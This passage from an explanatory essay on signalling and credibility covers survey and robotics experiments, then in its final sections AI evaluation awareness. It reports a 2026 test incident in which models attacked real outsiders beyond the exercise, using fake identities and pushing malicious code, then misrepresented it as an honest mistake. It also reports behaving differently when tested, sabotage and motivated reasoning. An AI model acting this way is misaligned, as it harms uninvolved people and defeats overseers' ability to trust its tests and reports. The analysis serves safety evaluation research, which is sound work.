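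Survey evidence on peaceful gestures is more discouraging. *Quick on the Draw* reports an experiment on a representative sample of the American public. Respondents saw the mobilisation of a small part of another state's army as credible evidence of hostility, but they did not see the removal of even a large part as conciliatory. The study calls this a negativity bias.

Reacting more strongly to mobilisation than to withdrawal is a bias only if the two moves are equally informative, and they may not be. Suppose 5% of benign states and 50% of hostile ones would mobilise, while 60% of benign states and 30% of hostile ones would withdraw troops, the hostile ones to buy time. A hostile state is then ten times as likely as a benign one to mobilise, but a benign state is only twice as likely as a hostile one to withdraw, so an unbiased observer would react much more strongly to the mobilisation.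 Survey respondents may have reasoned roughly this way, or they may just have been quick to think the worst. Their ratings are consistent with both explanations.

In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020) used two survey experiments on the American public, about the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme, to study who is willing to be reassured. Costly reassurance moved doves, who needed it least, more than hawks, who tend to favour force and distrust adversaries. The same signal therefore pushed the two groups further apart.

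The dove moved further than the hawk, so the two must disagree about how informative the gesture is. Their different starting points alone would have made the hawk move much further. In the earlier worked example, a likelihood ratio of 9 moved a suspicious observer from 10% to 50%, but it would move one who began at 90% only to about 99%.

The hawk may have good reason to think that a hostile Iran would also have signed, to escape economic sanctions. But if his only reason is that Iran is hostile and so must be cheating, he is using his suspicion twice, like the observers of Iraq's empty weapons sites. The experiments show that hawks and doves weigh reassurance differently, but not which group weighs it correctly. An actor who wants to reassure hawks may need to find out what evidence they would accept, because a costlier version of a gesture they have already explained away may do little.

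### A suspected motive

In everyday life, people often discount too little, inferring a person's lasting character from behaviour that the situation can entirely explain. Psychologists call this tendency the correspondence bias (Gilbert and Malone, 1995, *The Correspondence Bias*).

In a classic experiment by Edward Jones and Victor Harris, people read an essay that took one side of a political question and judged what its writer really thought. Some learned that the writer had chosen the side, and others that he had been told to take it. The second group still thought that the essay partly reflected the writer's own opinion. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022) note that Jones and Harris saw this as a departure from rational analysis, and that many later experiments found the same result in other social situations.

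Steven Fein, James Hilton and Dale Miller (1990), in *Suspicion of ulterior motivation and the correspondence bias*, found that people did not make the error when they suspected an ulterior motive. They had people read a student's essay and judge his real opinion. Readers who knew that the student had been assigned his position still inferred that he believed it. Other readers knew that he had chosen his position freely, but that a professor whose approval he needed held strong views on the same side. These readers suspected him of flattering the professor and did not infer that he believed what he had written.

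Readers gave less weight to the essay when the student chose the position than when the professor assigned it, which looks like the wrong way round. Suppose 100 students agree with the professor and 100 disagree. If the professor assigns the position, all 200 write the same kind of essay, and readers can't tell from it what any of them believes. If the students are free to choose, perhaps 90 of those who agree and 50 of those who disagree will take the professor's side. An essay on that side is then nearly twice as likely to come from a student who agrees as from one who disagrees, so it deserves more weight than the assigned essay.

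Fein and his colleagues thought that suspicion makes people consider an actor's motives more carefully. On this account, readers of the assigned essay knew that the writer's position was assigned but did not think through what this implied, whereas a hint of insincerity led other readers to consider the writer's motives. If governments judge each other in the same way, a state that disarms because a treaty forces it to might get more credit for peaceful intentions than one that disarms freely but also has something to gain.

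A passionate essay could reveal something about a student even if he was assigned his side, because students may argue half-heartedly for views they dislike. Also, the researchers supplied the ulterior motive, while observers outside a laboratory have to think of one themselves, which hawks seem to find easy.

### Helping without asking the price

Suppose you ask two friends to drive you to the airport. One agrees at once, and the other first asks what time the flight leaves. Both then drive you there, but many people would trust the first friend more, because he did not seem to be weighing whether the favour was worth it.

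*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) used two economic games to test whether people cooperate without weighing the cost in order to signal that they can be trusted. In the first, people could check exactly what helping someone else would cost them before deciding whether to help, and helping without checking counted as uncalculating. In the second, the researchers measured how long people spent considering the cost. In both games, they varied whether other people would be able to see how the decision was made.

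In one study, people were more likely to help without weighing the cost when others could see how they decided. Observers trusted these helpers more than those who weighed the cost first. The helpers who didn't weigh the cost were in fact more trustworthy, so observers were right to trust them more, even though their behaviour was partly for an audience.

The two findings are compatible because ignoring the cost is riskier for some people than for others. Suppose a favour will cost either 1 or 9 points, with equal probability. A devoted friend values helping at 10 points, so she would help in either case and loses nothing by agreeing without asking the cost. A less devoted friend values helping at 3 points. If he asks first, he will help only when the cost is 1, and will gain 1 point on average. If he agrees without asking, he will lose 2 points on average. He therefore gives up an average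 of 3 points to look as devoted as she is, and will do so only if being trusted is worth more than that to him. This is Spence's condition again, and it can hold without either friend being aware of it.

Uncalculating help is therefore an index in Jervis's sense, since observers treat it as tied to a person's character. It is also a manipulated index to the extent that people do it to be seen. Suppose that in private 40 of 100 trustworthy people and 20 of 100 untrustworthy people help without looking at the cost, and that in public the numbers rise to 60 and 30. A third of the public help is then put on for the audience, but a trustworthy person is still twice as likely as an untrustworthy one to help this way. Observers should discount such help only if being watched increases it by a larger proportion among untrustworthy people than among trustworthy ones, not merely because some of it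 is staged.

The evidence for this result is weaker now than it was in 2016. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, tried to replicate one central finding from each of 26 online experiments published in the same journal between 2015 and 2018. They chose most of the experiments by how likely other researchers thought they were to replicate, but picked the one by Jordan and colleagues at random. Their replication of that experiment had 1,826 participants, compared with 735 in the original. *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, records it as a failure and lists no other attempt.

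The replication failed in the sense that it did not find a statistically significant effect in the original direction. It had a 90% chance of detecting an effect two-thirds the size of the original, so a much smaller effect could still exist. Only 14 of the 26 findings replicated, and the average effect was 45% of its original size.

Holzmeister and colleagues caution that whether one result in a paper replicates does not necessarily show whether the others will. But the claim that people stage uncalculating cooperation, and that it still works as an index, requires two separate findings to hold: people calculate less when watched, and uncalculating helpers are more trustworthy than others. If only the second holds, uncalculating help may be a good index, but it is not an example of a staged one. If only the first holds, people stage the behaviour, but it does not indicate that they are trustworthy.

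Other displays that theorists expected to be hard to fake have also proved to be poor guides to intentions. One theory holds that emotions such as sympathy make people generous and also produce visible signs of an intention to cooperate, which a selfish person would find difficult to imitate. Cooperators could then recognise each other and avoid being exploited. *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers* tested whether people could tell who would cheat them after an ordinary conversation, and found that they could not. This casts some doubt on Holmes's argument that leaders can read intentions face to face, although leaders at a summit have more time, more at stake and usually a detailed file on the other person.

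### Showing and doing

Pupils rarely distrust a teacher's demonstration for being deliberate, though it is as deliberate as any diplomatic signal. In *Showing versus doing*, Mark Ho and colleagues (2016) studied how people change their behaviour when they want someone to learn from it. Participants moved through a grid of coloured tiles towards a goal, knowing which colours were safe and which would lose them points. Some were simply trying to do well. Others knew that another person would watch them and try to learn which colours were safe.

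People just doing the task tended to take an efficient route, which often left unclear what they knew. Someone who walks straight to the goal without touching a blue tile may be avoiding blue, or blue may just not be on the way. People showing the task chose routes that made the difference clearer, for example by going out of their way to cross a safe colour. Ho and his colleagues had predicted this with a model in which the demonstrator considers what an observer would infer from each possible route. They also found that standard programs for inferring goals from behaviour learned more from the showing than from the doing. The programs had not been built to recognise teaching, so the demonstrations must have been clearer in themselves.

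A human learner can infer more from a route when they know it is a demonstration. An unexplained detour across a blue tile looks like carelessness, but if a teacher takes the same detour, the learner can infer that blue is safe. Knowing that the behaviour is meant for an observer makes it stronger evidence here, whereas it made the behaviour of the student suspected of flattering his professor weaker evidence.

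The difference is what the actor gains if the observer gets it wrong. Ho's demonstrators had no reason to mislead anyone, so the learner did not have to consider how many dishonest teachers would have taken the same route. A competitor who wanted the learner to lose points might deliberately step on a dangerous blue tile, accepting a small loss to lure the learner onto it. The route would look the same, but a learner who suspected this would be right to give it less weight.

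In most attempts at reassurance, the two sides' interests partly align and partly conflict. In Quek's game, a resolved sender and the receiver both do better if the receiver believes the threat and stays out, so they have a common interest in clear communication. But a bluffer also wants the receiver to stay out, which makes it hard for the receiver to know whether to believe the threat. A nervous neighbour has the same difficulty with a benign government, because a hostile one would also want to seem benign.

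Comparing these studies cannot show how much of the discounting is due to conflicting interests, because they also differ in their tasks, stakes and participants. A better test would show everyone the same deliberate display and vary only whether the actor would benefit from misleading them. The experiment by Fein and his colleagues comes close because it varied what readers knew about the student's motives, but it used a student who had no choice as the comparison. A fairer comparison would be a student who chose freely and whose professor had no known opinion. This would show how much credibility a sincere student loses when readers know the student has something to gain.

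## Road and robot experiments on displays and movement

A driverless car can indicate to a pedestrian that it is going to stop with a lamp or text display, which engineers call an external human–machine interface, or by slowing down. The display is a signal in Jervis's sense, because people have to learn what it means and a car that is about to drive on can light a lamp as easily as one that is about to stop. Braking is more like an index, because a car that has slowed down is closer to stopping regardless of what anyone believes.

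Experimenters can program a car's display and its braking separately, and they know whether the car will stop. Instead of asking a pedestrian for an opinion, they can watch whether the pedestrian steps into the road.

### When the light and the car disagree

Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, tested how people respond when a car's display conflicts with its movement. Sixty students and university employees each faced 50 approaching cars in a room-sized simulator in Leeds. Each car came round a corner at 30 miles an hour. In some trials it braked to a stop, and in three-quarters of those a bright band around the top of the car and its grille began to pulse, either a second before the braking started or a second after. The researchers had told everyone that a lit band meant the car was giving way. In trials 37 and 50 the band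 lit up, but the car drove on without slowing.

The researchers excluded seven people who had often walked in front of cars that were not stopping. In the first of these failure trials, 19 of the other 53 (36%) were on the road when the car passed. This had happened only four times in total across the 12 earlier trials in which the car drove on with its band dark.

Almost everyone first walked to the kerb and stopped. The people who were still on the road when the car passed had set off as soon as the band lit up, when the car was 38 metres away and less than three seconds from reaching them. Some others stepped out, saw that the car was not slowing and stepped back. So most people checked the car's movement in time, but about a third acted on the signal before checking the index.

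The light had been right 19 times out of 19, counting a practice trial, so it was reasonable for the pedestrian to believe it. Even so, stepping out because of the light alone was not reasonable. A light that failed one time in ten would still have about a 14% chance of working 19 times in a row, and the pedestrian would be risking being run over to save a second or so.

Average trust fell to about 2 on a ten-point scale in the failure trials and recovered almost at once when the light worked again. In the second failure trial, none of the 28 people used to an early light were on the road, compared with five of the 25 used to a late one. The researchers had expected early lights to make people more careless. They suggest that an early light gave people time to wait and check the braking, and that people learned to do this after the first failure.

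Other work confirms that movement usually influences people more than displays do. In *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024), a pedestrian icon on a car that was giving way shortened decisions by more than a second, but an icon on a car that was not giving way made no significant difference to decision time. *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2026) uses the car's movement as the baseline for judging displays, and questions whether saving about a second justifies the cost of installing them.

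Recent studies also add to concerns about over-trust. In a survey reported in *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025), 75% of respondents trusted a fully driverless vehicle more when it had a display. The share who said they would cross immediately rose from 0.65% without a display to 8.5% with one.

A display can mislead even when it is accurate. In *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) had 45 young adults cross a virtual road with two lanes of driverless cars, in scenes where the cars in one lane gave way and those in the other did not. Some cars displayed text addressed to the pedestrian, such as "Walk", and others text about the car, such as "Braking".

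| Cars with text | Average wait before crossing |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7 seconds |
| Near lane only, text about the car | 8.9 seconds |
| Near lane only, text addressed to the pedestrian | 7.6 seconds |
| Both lanes | 13.4 to 15.0 seconds |

One set of displays made decisions quicker, but two sets made them slower than no displays did. The researchers counted pedestrians as misled if they spent unusually little time looking at and waiting for the cars that were not stopping. Pedestrians were misled in 22.5% of cases when the near cars gave way and the far ones did not. The text on the near cars was true of those cars, but some people seem to have taken it as true of the whole road. Text addressed to the pedestrian misled people more often than text about the car, although participants rated it as more useful and satisfying. The measure is indirect, since a person can glance at a car and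 still judge it correctly.

### Braking that pedestrians can read

Braking can also be hard to interpret, because a car may be slowing for traffic ahead rather than for the pedestrian. Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024) studied this ambiguity in *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?* In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces* (2025), some participants who saw a car give way without any display thought it had malfunctioned.

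Ordinary braking also looks a lot like not braking. Amann, Probst and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model*, explain this with the time gap, which is how long the car would take to reach the pedestrian at its current speed. Suppose a car is 40 metres away and travelling at 48 km/h, so that the gap is 3 seconds. One second later, the pedestrian could see any of the following:

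| What the car did | Distance left | Speed | Time gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept its speed | 26.7 m | 48 km/h | 2.0 s |
| Braked just hard enough to stop at the pedestrian | 27.8 m | 40 km/h | 2.5 s |
| Braked twice as hard | 28.9 m | 32 km/h | 3.25 s |

If a car brakes just hard enough to stop safely, the time gap between it and a pedestrian keeps shrinking until the car is almost at a standstill. A pedestrian who thought 3 seconds was too short will see 2.5 seconds, then 2, and has no reason to step out. The gap stops shrinking straight away only if the car brakes at least twice as hard as it needs to. The car can then ease off and roll forward slowly. Braking this way is legible behaviour in the strict sense, but it makes the drive somewhat less comfortable and efficient.

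Amann and colleagues built a planner that makes this trade-off. It generates many ways of slowing down, estimates how likely the pedestrian is to cross in each case, and weighs that against the drawbacks for both sides. The estimate rises with the size of the gap and with how fast the gap is growing. The planner also assumes that people look repeatedly before they decide, so a brief touch on the brakes is likely to go unnoticed. It has worked in simulations without real pedestrians, and its pedestrian model uses figures approximated from earlier studies.

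Early, hard braking is a manipulated index because engineers arrange it for pedestrians to see. It is still good evidence because a car that has lost a third of its speed cannot regain it instantly. A tiger's scratch marks are reliable for a similar reason. A lamp, by contrast, can be lit however the car is moving.

Roboticists have disagreed about whether to separate signals from unstaged evidence at all when a designer is responsible for both. An earlier typology by Hegel and colleagues distinguished signals, which a designer creates in order to influence people, from cues, which are any features that people can use to learn about the robot. Holthaus, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Communicative Robot Signals*, drop the distinction because roboticists create a robot's appearance and its behaviour at about the same time, and both for communication. They classify every robot signal by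 five properties instead:

- whether it imitates people or animals, or is artificial
- whether the designer intended it or it is a by-product
- whether it refers to the robot's own state or to something outside it
- whether it is honest or deceptive
- whether it is explicit or needs interpretation.

The second property keeps much of what Jervis cared about. For example, one robot turns in a circle to reset its navigation system. The turn is unstaged evidence, since nobody designed it to be seen, but people watching have still misread it as confusion or extra care. The scheme also treats intention and honesty as separate properties, so a display can be both deliberate and truthful.

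### How a robot computes a legible path

To move legibly, a robot needs a model of what an observer will infer. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, assume that people expect efficient movement. If a robot is reaching for a cup, an observer should expect it to take roughly the most efficient path and should consider less efficient paths less likely.

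For each possible goal, the robot calculates a detour. This is the cost of the path so far, plus the cheapest way of reaching the goal from the current position, minus the cheapest way of reaching it from the start. The observer's probability for each goal is then

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−detour).

Suppose the two cups in the earlier example stand 28 cm apart, each 50 cm from the robot's hand, and the observer at first considers both equally likely to be the robot's goal. The observer judges paths by their length, and every extra 10 cm of detour makes a goal about 2.7 times less likely. The robot wants the left cup. The table shows what the observer should believe once the hand has moved 25 cm in a straight line.

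| Direction of the first 25 cm | Distance left to left cup | Distance left to right cup | Probability of left cup | Whole path to left cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight at the left cup | 25 cm | 32 cm | 67% | 50 cm |
| Wide to the left | 28 cm | 40 cm | 77% | 53 cm |
| Wide to the right | 40 cm | 28 cm | 23% | 65 cm |

The direct path is the most predictable, the one an observer who already knew the goal would expect, but it is not the most legible. A 3 cm detour by the robot raises the observer's confidence by ten percentage points. People demonstrating a route in Ho's grid experiment took similar informative detours.

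The robot scores a path by averaging the probability of the true goal over the whole movement, giving more weight to the early part. To find the best path, it starts with the direct one and repeatedly bends it in the direction that most improves the score.

In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa found that with two goals this calculation can bend the path outwards without limit. They therefore capped the path's inefficiency and tested different caps on 297 people, who watched a dot move slowly towards one of two goals and stopped the video when they felt sure which it was. Moderate exaggeration helped people give the right answer sooner, but further exaggeration brought no more benefit. In a follow-up with 90 people, viewers were more confident after moderate exaggeration than after either the direct path or an extreme one. Extreme exaggeration made people more likely to think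 that the dot was heading for neither goal. The formula fails here because it assumes the observer is still comparing the two goals, but the observer may have begun to wonder whether the robot is broken.

### Using the same calculation to mislead

The pedestrians and viewers in these experiments might have wondered whether a light worked, but they had little reason to suspect deception, because a carmaker gains nothing by misleading people into stepping into the road. The results therefore show how people weigh evidence that may be faulty or unclear, not how they weigh evidence that may be deliberately misleading.

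The same formula can be used to make a robot's movement deceptive. In *Deceptive robot motion*, Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015) had a robot choose the path that kept the inferred probability of its true goal as low as possible. In their example, a robot whose goal is the left cup first swings wide to the right. Halfway through, its movement is identical to that of a robot actually reaching for the right cup and exaggerating the motion.

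The swing, however, adds 3 cm to the honest robot's path and 15 cm to the deceiver's. As in Spence's model, the display burdens the dishonest actor more, but the extra 12 cm is too little to deter a robot that has anything to gain from deception.

Dragan and colleagues then made the robot an opponent. Twelve people played a game in which they guessed which of two bottles a robot arm was reaching for and tried to grab it first. The arm moved directly in two practice rounds and deceptively in the third. Afterwards, people rated the robot as a better adversary and less trustworthy. Several explained that it had kept to the rules but they now knew it could trick them. One person's trust did not fall, because he thought the robot had done nothing wrong.

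Only seven of the 12 participants thought the deception was intentional. Two of the others attributed the movement to a programmer, and three gave a mechanical explanation, such as the arm needing to stretch out first. Hawks explain away an adversary's concessions by attributing them to another motive, and here similar reasoning led people to excuse a deceiver. Trust seemed to fall further among those who saw the trick as deliberate, but with so few participants this is only a hint.

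When the researchers asked six people to mislead someone with their own arm movements, one chose to reach for the wrong object in the ordinary way. He explained that in a game, exaggerating the movement would make an opponent suspect a trick.

A final experiment tested whether observers learn to discount the display. Fifty-one people watched a dot move towards one of two goals in six rounds, guessed its goal halfway and then saw where it went. For one group, the dot exaggerated its movement towards the wrong goal in every round. This fooled everyone in the first round but far fewer by the sixth, since anyone who notices that a robot always misleads can work out its real goal.

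For another group, the robot mixed honest and deceptive exaggeration. The game-theoretic strategy is to choose between them at random, using each half the time, which gives the movement a likelihood ratio of 1 and makes it worthless as evidence. In the researchers' sequence, the dot misled people in rounds 1, 2, 4 and 6 and moved honestly in rounds 3 and 5. Anyone who always believed it would have been wrong four times out of six, yet people in this group still tended to believe it in the last round. Six rounds may be too few for people to learn to ignore a movement. *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception* (2019) likewise found that a robot could keep deceiving people over repeated encounters by varying its misleading paths.

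## Tests of AI models that may know they are being watched

An AI model's instructions, files and surroundings can contain hints that it is in a test, and the model may behave differently if it notices them. The dot in the deceptive-motion experiments, by contrast, moved the same way whether or not anyone was studying it.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, distinguishes tests of what a model can do from tests of whether it will misbehave when it has the chance, and regards the second kind as much harder. A model that solves a hard problem has shown that it can solve it, much as a tiger's high scratch marks show its size. But a model may behave well only when tested, so its good behaviour in a test is an index of how it tends to act across situations only if it does not adjust to being tested.

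Suppose that well-disposed models refuse a harmful shortcut in 95% of tests, and that badly disposed models refuse it in only 20% of the tests they mistake for real work. If badly disposed models recognise none of the tests, a refusal has a likelihood ratio of almost 5 in favour of the model being well disposed. If they recognise 40% of the tests and refuse in 95% of those, they refuse in half of all tests, and the ratio falls to 1.9. If they recognise every test, the ratio is 1, and a refusal gives no evidence of the model's disposition.

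As models recognise more tests, misconduct remains informative for longer than refusal does. When badly disposed models recognise 40% of the tests, they still take the shortcut in half of all tests, compared with 5% for well-disposed models. Taking the shortcut is therefore strong evidence against a model, even though refusing it would be only weak evidence in the model's favour.

This problem can arise even when a model does not plan to deceive anyone. In *AI Deception*, Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025) define deception by its effects, without assuming that the model intends to mislead. They warn that models "may optimize for appearing aligned rather than being aligned". Developers can reward only the behaviour they see, so training may make a model careful mainly in situations that resemble training and testing.

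### Measuring evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell, or its tendency to suspect, that it is being tested. The simplest way to measure the ability is to ask models whether an interaction comes from a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) did this with 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

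A model that can recognise a test when asked may never consider the possibility while it is working. Researchers can look for such suspicions in its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer or act. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined the reasoning of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 during simulated hacking exercises, then asked it what the exercises were for. They were really a test of alignment, which here means whether a model respects the limits people set for it. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, but in 45% of its answers when asked afterwards. It may have suspected this during the exercise without writing it down, or the question may have given it the idea.

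A third method looks inside the model. For its recent models, Anthropic has an investigator with tools for interpreting internal activity review each transcript, and another model then scores the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more for evaluation awareness means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, compares the figures Anthropic has published:

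| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures do not show whether awareness made the models behave better or worse, or by how much, and cheema criticises Anthropic for not reporting this. A model that recognised every test but behaved as it does outside tests would still give trustworthy results. Anthropic asks for this consistency, which cheema calls evaluation invariance, in its published principles for Claude, the model family that includes Mythos and Opus.

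Testers also have trouble hiding who they are. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that an AI agent in one of its sandboxes (sealed-off computer environments) had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was, despite initial countermeasures. The same month, the institute tested whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way in safety research. It found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and Opus 4.7 never did, but advised caution, partly because evaluation awareness was increasing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

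### The incident of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of its testing systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute had been running a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. To see what the models could do at their best, the institute had given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking.

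According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, a model acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 failed to solve the exercise by permitted means, then submitted a malicious change to open-source software maintained by a developer unconnected to the exercise. It used fake identities to press the developer to accept the change. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) recounts that an outsider examined the change and warned that it was malicious. Mythos 5 then called the problem an honest mistake, appeared to correct it and tried to add the malicious code again. The developer never accepted the change, and the institute found no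 resulting harm.

Errors in some of the exercises made the intended solution appear off limits, which may have led Mythos 5 to try other routes. But the model also went outside the exercise in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published in October, reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic judged the case about as serious as an earlier one in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic thought the model strayed somewhat less from its task in the new case because it had tried permitted methods first.

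The institute was testing the model's hacking ability, not its conduct. Mythos 5 knew it was in an exercise but had little reason to be on its best behaviour, so its actions are unusually good evidence of its dispositions. Tests of its conduct had given less cause for concern, and before the incident Anthropic had reported that Mythos 5 was roughly comparable to the earlier Opus 4.8 in such tests. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, which describes that model's pre-release tests, raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing this and similar incidents.

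### Telling the model that its target was real

Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had really mistaken them for characters, correcting the mistake should have stopped the attack.

Järviniemi and colleagues at the institute tested this in a simulator with no internet connection. During a long task, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added as many as 16 statements or hints that the developer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real. In some runs they let the model continue its task, and in others they asked it about the developer and the rules.

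With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the rules. But even with all 16, which gave information about the harm, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25.

Mythos 5's answers were poor evidence of what it would do. Someone who had only questioned it would have concluded that it understood the situation and would leave the developer alone. In Jervis's terms, the answers were signals, which a well-disposed or a badly disposed model could give equally easily. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's alignment training may have influenced how Mythos 5 answers direct questions more than how it acts during long, difficult tasks. They lacked the details of the training needed to check this.

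Five other models (Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) also often continued the attack in conditions where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. The size of the gap between what models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, the gap was clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Opus 5.5 did not continue the attack in any run.

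When asked whether the developer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking he was not. For example, his project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, and the model took this as a sign that he was an AI planted by the organisers. But human programmers who use such assistants have these files too, so the file was only weak evidence that he was an AI. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated.

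Random errors would have gone in both directions. Mythos 5 also made these errors more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability probably does not explain them. The researchers call the pattern motivated reasoning. They think its purpose was probably to let the model complete the task, since an attack on a simulated developer would have been allowed. They suspect training favoured conclusions that let the model finish its work, but their evidence for this is indirect.

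### Why newer models behaved better

The institute also tested whether other models would start such an attack themselves. It built 100 simulated hacking exercises and ran each one several times with eight models. In each exercise, the model had a permitted target and a history of failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason in its chain of thought for not going through with an attack.

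| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or against the rules |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or against the rules |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or against the rules |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or against the rules |
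| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or against the rules |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have a perfect record, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it saw practical obstacles, so it might behave worse where an attack was easier. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because it ran out of space for its reasoning in 153 of its 200 runs.

Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, the three Anthropic models released after Mythos 5, almost never tried to deliver malicious code, but they were much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test. Their dispositions may have improved, or they may have behaved better because they thought somebody was checking. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggested better alignment training as a possible cause, while UK AISI said it could not rule out evaluation awareness.

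The reasons these models gave for holding back do not establish their actual motives. A model that cared about the outsider would write that an attack was harmful, but a model that suspected the examiners were reading might write the same thing.

The size of the improvement is more informative. Suppose Mythos 5.1 was no better disposed than Mythos 5 but behaved perfectly whenever it recognised a test. If it recognised 35% of the runs, the share in which awareness shaped its choices in Anthropic's own audits, it would have tried to deliver malicious code in about 117 of its 300 runs, but it did so in only one. Recognition alone could explain that result only if the model recognised more than 99% of the runs. This is possible, because the institute's exercises may have been easier to recognise than Anthropic's audits, and a model can suspect a test without writing that down. But it is a lot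 to assume, and some real improvement seems likely.

Evaluation awareness still greatly increases the uncertainty. If the 300 runs were independent, finding no attempts would mean the true rate is probably below 1%. But if Opus 5.5 recognised 270 of them as tests, only the other 30 would show how it behaves when it does not suspect a test, and finding no attempts in 30 runs is consistent with a rate of nearly 10%. The runs were also not fully independent, since each exercise appeared three times.

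The replay of the July incident is another reason for caution. Mythos 5.1 often continued the attack that Mythos 5 had begun, even though it almost never attacked in the new exercises. It may have become less willing to start an attack but not much more willing to abandon one. Opus 5.5 did abandon the attack, but the researchers think this was partly because it suspected that its alignment was being tested.

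To test whether a model's dispositions have improved or it only behaves better when it thinks it is being watched, researchers could give it the same task in several versions that differ only in how much they look like a test. Its attack rate in the most realistic versions should stay low if its dispositions have improved, and rise if it was only responding to observation. Comparing runs in which the model said it suspected a test with runs in which it did not would be less reliable, because the exercises that look most artificial may also be the ones where an attack is least tempting. A developer with access to the model's internal activity could also try to suppress its recognition of the test and see whether its conduct changes.

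Suspecting that an exercise is simulated is different from suspecting that it is a test of alignment, and it can bias results the other way. A model that thinks its victims are imaginary may do things it would not do to real people. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack on the real internet. But the attacks broke the rules of the exercise even if everything was simulated.

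Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 said that a real developer was part of a simulation, and OpenAI has found such reasoning in 0.76% of its internal traffic from real use. In other cases, the model had better reason to make this mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but gained access to real computer systems because the test environment was wrongly connected to the internet.

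### Written reasoning

The institute relied heavily on Mythos 5's chain of thought to work out why the model had attacked. A model writes this text mainly to reason through its task, not to tell anyone what it intends. Researchers have therefore valued it for much the same reason that an intelligence service values an intercepted letter.

Korbak and colleagues, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), argue that developers should try to preserve this property. On a sufficiently hard task, a model cannot carry out every step internally, so it has to use its written reasoning as working memory. Some of the thinking behind a complicated harmful plan would then have to appear in words that a person or a monitoring program can read. On easier tasks a model could leave its intentions out, although models often write them down anyway. Korbak and colleagues call this opportunity for monitoring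 fragile, since future models might reason without words or stop writing in a form that people can follow. Training a model on its written reasoning can also make that reasoning less trustworthy as evidence. The paper asks developers to measure how well monitors can use a model's reasoning, and to consider the results when deciding how to train and release models.
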